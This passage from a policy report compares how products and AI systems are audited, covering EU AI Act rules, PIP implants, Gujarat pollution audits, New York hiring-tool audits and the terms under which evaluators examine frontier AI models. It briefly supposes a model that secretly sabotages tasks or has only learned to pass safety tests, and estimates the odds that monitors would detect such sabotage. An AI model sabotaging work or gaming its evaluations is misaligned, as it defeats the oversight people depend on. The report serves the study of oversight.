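OpenAI agreed the scope with each organisation in advance, and the evaluators have some freedom within it. METR, for example, sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments, but only for the one training run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.

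Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. They can read the models' raw "chains of thought", the text a model produces while working towards an answer. They can also ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

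Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Goodfire's position is less clear-cut, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

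OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will examine at least one. This is a serious restriction, because access to unreleased models is one of the main reasons to embed evaluators. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions.

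Apollo's terms bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, but they also restrict how Apollo can use what it hears in conversation. If an engineer mentions over lunch that a team skipped a safety test, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from the test records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI's protocols also include "responsible disclosure periods", which can delay publication.

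Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who complained that the assessments' scopes are very narrow and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If someone whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

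OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027, although the details are not settled. Von Arx's complaint is still reasonable, because the people who see a problem are not always the ones a company would choose for an interview.

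### Can a bad finding stop a release?

Under the published terms, none of these evaluators has a notified body's power to keep a system off the market. Anthropic can release a frontier model even if METR publishes a damning report about it.

Evaluators do publish unwelcome findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed mainly because of other evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the company's report alone.

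METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it assessed. Even an evaluator with a veto could not have used that finding to prevent anything the company had done with the models in the meantime.

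Publicity can still change what a company does. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. But the companies made those decisions themselves and can reverse them without asking an evaluator.

### Four levels of assurance

"Independent evaluation" can therefore mean reading a company's summary, working at a desk in its office for six weeks, or having access for years. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to tell such arrangements apart. AAL-1 audits examine particular systems for a limited time, while AAL-4 verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. AAL-1 is the proposed baseline for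 frontier developers, and AAL-2 is the proposed near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

The levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify, not how safe the model is. A dangerous model could receive a very thorough audit, so "AAL-2" in an advertisement would not be a safety rating.

Ruling out deception is the hardest part of the scale. Like PIP, an AI company could show evaluators one set of records and keep another, and six weeks of reading selected transcripts might not reveal it. An evaluator could rule this out only by knowing which records exist and whether the company has altered them. Continuous access helps only if it covers the company's systems as a whole.

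### What the EU and the United States ask for

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Companies whose models pose a "systemic risk", in practice those trained with the most computing power, must evaluate them and try to make them fail, but the Act doesn't require an outsider to do this.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further by requiring signatories to have independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to doing their own testing. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk and adequate information security, and the company must give them enough access, information, time and resources. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed it.

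Under the code, a company can do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed. The second is when the company searched early, for instance with a public call, and found nobody qualified. It must then take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is realistic while there are so few evaluators, but it may be easier to use for a company that sets demanding security conditions.

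Under the code, the company chooses its evaluators and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but the Commission can overrule that decision. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). It can also fine a company solely for refusing a request for information. The AI Office does this work for the Commission and receives technical assistance from METR. The office also has a role in some conformity assessments of AI systems.

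American government testing before release also began with agreements, which the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. Its testers could recommend safety improvements, but the agreements did not require their approval for release. The government would need another power, such as export controls, to block a model. A company may find it hard to refuse a formally voluntary request from officials who have such a power.

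The main American commitment on outside evaluators is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which Anthropic and other companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Almost any degree of access could satisfy a pledge to "partner" with evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's four agreements plausibly fulfil the Accord, but not Altman's earlier promise of employee-like access.

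### Better access, on the company's terms

The case for embedded evaluators is that they can examine much more of a model's work than outside testers can. Suppose a model secretly sabotages one task in 10,000. An outside tester who gives it 3,000 tasks has only about a 26% chance (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) of seeing any sabotage. An embedded evaluator might search 100,000 records of past work. Even if the search tool catches only 80% of the sabotage in those records, the chance of finding at least one case is above 99.9%, assuming the cases are independent.

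Embedded evaluators can also ask engineers why a strange result occurred and change their tests the next day. Few certifiers have staff who could do this with a frontier model, and methods change too quickly for a fixed checklist to stay useful.

But the calculation assumes that the sabotage could appear in any of the records. If it happened in a training run outside the agreed scope, the evaluator has no chance of finding it in the records the company provides, however many there are. This is why the right to report refused requests, which Transluce has, is valuable. Readers of those reports can't learn what OpenAI withheld, but they can learn which areas the evaluator was unable to examine.

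Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

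METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence that METR does not simply protect the company. The objection about authority remains, because Anthropic could end METR's access or renew it on narrower terms. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiner after a bad report. Ending or narrowing METR's access would bring Anthropic bad publicity, which is likely to deter it more while the public is paying attention.

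An evaluator that depends on companies' goodwill may also soften its demands before any company makes a threat. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The companies approved which non-public information METR disclosed, and each could have left without METR announcing it. The option to leave unannounced makes companies easier to recruit but can distort the results. If eight companies joined a similar exercise, three had serious problems, and two of those three left unannounced, readers would see one bad result among six instead of three among eight.

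A law on access would not solve a more basic problem that Cotra raises, which is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model that does well on a safety test may only have learned to pass that test. Cotra therefore thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing", and wants companies to publish the evidence itself so that others can dispute it and standards can develop. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare and that repeating a test may require access to the model itself.

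Anthropic's redactions show how hard it is to meet that demand. Some of the evidence could help competitors or attackers, so publishing everything would not be sensible. A second evaluator with the same access could check the first one's reasoning in private, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the pollution readings. This check would be more convincing if neither evaluator needed the company's permission to return.

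Legislators could keep the evaluators' expertise without leaving access up to the companies, by making access a legal duty and paying evaluators from a public or pooled fund. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators. Any such law would have to specify who chooses the evaluators and who decides on redactions, because a company that kept both powers could still control much of what the public learns.

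## What the nine cases share and where they differ

Frontier AI companies largely choose who evaluates them, as do the audited organisations in most of the other cases. The table compares all nine cases. For Gujarat, it describes the new system tested in the experiment.

| Case | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What the auditor sees | Standard applied | What the public sees | Who is liable | Who re-checks |
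|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stadium face recognition, EU | Provider (an authority assesses police systems) | Procedures, file and data; model as a last resort | AI Act, no maximum error rate | Registration, but not necessarily test results | Provider; auditor's liability untested | Notified body at intervals; public authority |
| Credit scoring, EU | No outside auditor | Provider checks its own procedures and file | AI Act, with limits the provider sets | Registration | Provider | Public authority, after sale |
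| Welfare model, Amsterdam | City chose and paid its advisers | City tested its own model and caseworkers | Fairness measure the city chose | Register entry; more after a records request | City | Journalists |
| AI medical devices, EU | Maker | Procedures and files, some by sampling; express right to data from 2028 | Device law, plus AI Act from 2028 | Little clinical evidence for class IIb | Maker; auditor if negligent | National authorities, for a sample |
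| PIP implants | PIP | Procedures, design file, staged production | 1993 device directive | Audit details, later, in court | PIP; in France also TÜV | French inspectors, in 2010 |
| Factories, Gujarat | Random draw; central pool pays | Smoke and waste water | Numerical legal limits | Reports go to factory and regulator | Factory; auditor can lose certification | Engineering colleges, 20% of readings |
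| Hiring tools, New York | Usually the employer | Applicant data from employer or vendor | Formula with no pass mark | Summary of results | Employer | City, mostly after complaints |
| AI assurance, UK | Client | What the client agrees to show | Varies | Nothing by general rule | Depends on contract and general law | UKAS, for accredited certifiers |
| Frontier AI companies | Company agrees to evaluator; funding varies | Agreed models, records and staff | Mostly evaluators' own methods | Reports, with redactions | Company, under general law | Nobody routinely |

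When auditors get deeper access, less is often published. New York's auditors may see only a spreadsheet of applicants, but the employer has to post the results. A notified body can examine training data, but nobody has to publish its tests. Frontier evaluators publish their findings, but without some of their best evidence. Companies probably open their records more readily when the findings stay confidential. The public then has to trust the auditor, so re-checks are most important when outsiders can see very little.

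Inspectors exposed the bad checks at PIP, engineering colleges did so in Gujarat, and a state auditor did so in New York. None of them was hired by the audited organisation. This is partly to be expected, because nobody records a failure unless an outsider looks for it. The cases are also a poor guide to how often audits fail. PIP is famous because its audits failed, and the AI Act's high-risk rules have not started to apply.

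### How the three checks combine

Suppose, using invented rates, that 100 systems each have one serious defect. The provider finds and fixes 70. An auditor that runs its own tests finds half of the remaining 30, and the deployer finds a fifth of the 15 still left, so 12 defective systems reach use. If the auditor only reads the provider's tests and finds a tenth of the 30, and the deployer still finds a fifth of the rest, about 22 defective systems reach use.

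| Defective systems left | Auditor runs its own tests | Auditor reads the provider's tests | No auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the provider's check | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| After the audit | 15 | 27 | 30 |
| After the deployer's check | 12 | about 22 | 24 |

An auditor should be judged by the share of the provider's missed defects it finds, which can be very different from its overall success rate. Suppose both auditors received all 100 systems before the provider had fixed any. The one that reads the provider's tests would find the 70 known defects and three more, or 73%. The one that runs its own tests might find 50%. The first looks better, but after a real audit it would leave 27 defects and the second about 15. An exam for auditors should therefore use real defects that providers have missed.

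A shallow audit can be worse than none if other people rely on it. If deployers skip their own checks because a system is certified, 27 defective systems reach use, compared with 24 when there is no audit and deployers do check. The provider may also become less careful. If the share of defective systems it catches fell from 70% to below about 67%, more would reach use with the shallow audit than with no audit, even if deployers still checked.

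*Frontier AI Auditing* warns of a similar danger in liability law. Some proposals would protect frontier developers from liability if they take certain precautions, such as submitting to audits. The paper argues that giving developers broad protection in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.

### Why the checks fail together

Three checkers that each find 70% of defects would together miss fewer than 3 in 100 if their mistakes were independent, but 30 in 100 if they all missed the same defects.

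Auditors can miss the same defects as providers partly because they use the same data. The credit-scoring company has no repayment records for people whom banks turned away, so neither the bank nor an auditor that reuses the company's data can tell whether the program would wrongly refuse them. Suppose 18 of the 30 defects that providers missed are invisible in the providers' data. One auditor using that data might find six of the other 12, and a second might find three more. Adding more auditors with the same data would never reveal the 18, but a single auditor with new data could find some of them.

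Shared assumptions can have the same effect without any shared data. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, by Mohamed Chahine Ghanem and Baidaa Al-Bander, cites a 1986 experiment in which 27 versions of a program, written independently from the same specification, failed together far more often than chance would predict. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone. If a provider, an auditor and a bank all define a good borrower as one who repays within a year, all three will accept a program that serves slower but reliable payers badly.

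AI tools used as checkers have this problem too. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine AI models judge the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel is worth about

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 2.6.

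The problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. An auditor who switches to a better AI tool could therefore find more faults overall but fewer of the ones the provider's own model missed.

### What the checkers need to tell one another

An auditor needs all of the provider's test results, including those from abandoned versions, and an account of where the data came from, so that it can check what the provider did not. The deployer needs to know under what conditions the results hold. The European Commission's edition of *Article 13* requires instructions that cover accuracy, robustness and limitations.

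The official text of the European Union's 2026 amendments strengthens this exchange for companies that build on someone else's system. If a firm turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants, the original provider must tell the firm about known limitations and failure modes, where relevant, and give it targeted access for testing. The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

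A check that relies on the provider's information can also miss the risks the provider missed. *Article 27*, in the European Commission's edition, requires a deployer to take that information into account when it assesses the risks to people. In similar cases, the deployer can rely on an assessment the provider made. A bank that does so gets no second opinion. It would learn more by comparing the provider's figures with a small test on its own applicants.

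Evidence also has to get back to the provider. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition, requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform first the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The duty does not cover police forces' sensitive operational data, so the provider of a police system may hear less about its failures than the provider of a stadium system. *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, including data that deployers may supply. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

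Neither duty requires the deployer to send its reports directly to the notified body. *Annex VII*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the provider to share "all necessary information" with the body, which also audits the provider periodically. Suppose a notified body expects at most five false alerts per match, based on its test, but clubs see 40. If the body does not learn of this until its next audit, it may use the same unrealistic test on another company's system before then. Deployers could prevent this by copying their incident reports to the notified body. Their impact assessments would also be useful to the body, but under Article 27 those go only to the authority.

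### Three grades for an audit

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every audit report include grades from 0 to 3 for three kinds of independence. They designed their protocol for AI agents, which use tools and act with little supervision, but most of it also makes sense for other audits.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What do the auditor's AI tools share with the audited system? | Who could have altered the evidence? |
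|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, tools and hosting | The system, which wrote its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Some tools or hosting, with a different model version | The company, which controls the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited one pays | At most a cloud service | Nobody after an outsider has witnessed the records, but the company could have invented them earlier |
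| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor | No AI component, and the data arrive by a separate route | Nobody, unless someone breaks the secure hardware that produced the records |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because a single weakness can produce an undeserved good report. A bribed auditor may approve an unsafe system, and an honest one can be fooled by forged records. If a company does not disclose which AI components it uses, the second grade cannot exceed 1.

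The protocol asks for a statement of scope with each important record, separate from the grades. The statement covers which population the record came from, what the auditor left out and why, and whether the observation was complete. Even a record that nobody could have altered can mislead readers if it covers only half of the cases.

The paper also calculates what the grades might mean for finding faults. An outside firm that uses the same family of AI models as the audited system would find and report 8.9% of faults of the worst-detected kind. An in-house team with a different model and well-protected records would manage 51.6%. These figures depend on assumed values, such as the assumption that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses have a cause it shares with the audited system. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against treating them as real detection rates.

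The calculation also shows a problem with using the lowest grade as a pass mark. The suggested minimum for high-risk systems is a 2 in every column, so the in-house team fails because it gets a 1 for who controls it. But an audit with exactly three 2s would pass, even though it would find only 45.8%. A buyer should therefore read all three grades.

Most bias audits in New York would get a 2 for who controls the auditor. The arithmetic can be done without AI, but the employer or vendor supplies the records and could change them, so the audits would get at most a 1 for evidence. The low overall grade fits what auditors said about their clients' data. The statement of scope would help even more, because the auditor would have to say whose applicants it pooled and how many it left out.

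The protocol works less well for Gujarat. The new system would score 3 for who controls the auditor, up from 2 for the old one. But the evidence grade depends on whether the audited organisation could have altered the records, and in Gujarat the auditors themselves invented readings. The protocol would reveal this only through a separate item, the auditor's own error rates, which are included if someone has measured them. The engineering colleges' re-checks provided such a measurement.

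The grades are sometimes hard to apply. The paper gives notified bodies a 3 for control, but under its rule, a separate organisation that the audited company pays gets a 2. The 2 fits the stadium company's auditor better. A 3 is easier to justify for a public authority that assesses a police system.

### Documents and the power to verify

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use a mathematical model to explain how a provider can have good documents and a harmful product. The provider decides how easy its system is to check and how much effort to put into reducing harm. Customers insist on a minimum of documentation, and the provider supplies only that minimum because more would cost money and make a penalty more likely. If it also puts less effort into reducing harm than would be best for society, the result is "proxy compliance".

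A customer could monitor the system itself, but it has less reason to do so if switching to another provider is expensive. In the simplest case the customer does not monitor at all. Let *F* be the penalty for harm, *k* the cost of reducing it, *p* the chance that the provider's documents yield usable evidence, and Δ (delta) the extra exposure that comes from independent checking. The provider's best level of effort is then

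*e* = *F* × (*p* + Δ)/*k*.

In the paper's worked example, *F* and *k* are both 1, *p* is 0.18, and the chance of harm is 0.6 − *e*. With no independent checking, the chance of harm is 42%. Raising Δ to 0.42 brings it to zero. A little monitoring by customers reduces the chance of harm to 37% when switching is expensive and 27% when switching is easier.

The numbers are illustrative. Harm falls to zero because each unit of effort in the model removes the same amount of risk, whereas in practice the last faults are usually the hardest to remove. The distinction between *p* and Δ is more useful than the numbers. An auditor who only reads the provider's file adds little to Δ, and Burnat and Davidson note that a ceremonial audit can become a form of proxy compliance.

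The Gujarat experiment supports the model fairly well. The model predicts that more independent checking will narrow the gap between reported and measured results and lead companies to reduce harm, and both happened. The dirtiest factories, which faced the most serious penalties, made most of the reductions. This also fits the model, which multiplies the penalty by the chance of exposure. But independent checking was only one of the experiment's four changes.

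New York fits the model less well. The model assumes that companies always meet the documentation minimum, since nobody would buy from them otherwise. But the Cornell students found few audits, though some employers may not have needed one. Without enforcement, companies may not even produce the paperwork. Local Law 144 also sets no penalty for a bad impact ratio, so *F* is close to zero unless someone brings a discrimination case. When *F* is that low, even a perfect audit changes almost nothing in the formula.

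### Public review before sale

A public agency could do the auditor's job without depending on the provider for business. Because it would see every company's product, it could also notice when three providers had trained on the same flawed data. Under *Article 43* of the AI Act (European Commission edition), public authorities already do this job for police and migration systems that need an outside assessment.

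But a public reviewer examines a system at the same stage as a private one, so it faces the same limits. If it only read the provider's tests, it too might find just three of the 30 missed defects. The FDA's reliance on comparisons with older devices shows that a public review can also be shallow.

A new American licensing agency for AI could also take years to create, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025). Its criteria could not be arbitrary, and it would have to revise them often as the technology changed, usually after a period of public comment. In Europe, a new agency would recruit from the same small group of specialists as the notified bodies. Public review therefore seems most worthwhile for a limited set of systems, particularly those the state uses against individuals.

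### Policing after sale

Authorities that police products on sale can find problems that no test before sale would reveal, including rare errors, misuse and changes made after certification. CMS notes that an authority can order the withdrawal or recall of systems that break the rules, and can also require measures against a system that complies with the AI Act but still endangers people.

The authorities' access is similar to a notified body's. *Article 74*, in the European Commission's edition, gives them access to the provider's documentation and data sets, where relevant to their task. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

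The AI Office has further powers over the systems it supervises, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Under the 2026 amendments it can enter offices, copy records, question staff and appoint outside auditors. If it finds a breach, it can recover its costs from the company. To force a company to cooperate, it can impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover. These powers are untested against breaches of the high-risk rules.

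How soon an authority finds a fault depends largely on where its evidence comes from. Suppose the stadium software wrongly flags one spectator in 5,000. A test of 3,000 people before sale has a 45% chance of producing at least one false alert. On a match day with 50,000 spectators, the software produces about ten false alerts. If one wrongly flagged person in 100 complains, and the authority investigates after five complaints, the investigation will start after about 50 match days and 500 false alerts. If the authority instead asks the club for its logs and the stewards' findings, it could see the problem after one match.

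| | Private audit before sale | Public review before sale | Policing after sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds most easily | Faults that its tests provoke | The same, plus faults common to several companies | Rare faults, misuse and later changes |
| Tends to miss | Faults absent from the test data, or that it has reason to overlook | Faults absent from the test data | Harm that victims cannot see and nobody records |
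| When it can act | Before anyone uses the product | Before anyone uses the product | Usually after some people have suffered harm |
| Main constraint | Provider usually chooses and pays | Skilled staff and time to set up | Skilled staff and records from use |

Policing is a reasonable substitute for an audit when harm is visible and easy to reverse. It works poorly for the chest scan tool because some patients can no longer be cured by the time missed cancers show up in the records. It also works poorly for credit scoring if the authority waits for complaints, since rejected applicants cannot tell whether the program treated them unfairly.

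An authority could at any time pick systems on sale at random and test them on data the provider has never seen. If a system has a certificate, the authority would also be re-checking the auditor's work, as the colleges did in Gujarat. For the listed systems that providers assess themselves, this might be the first outside test.
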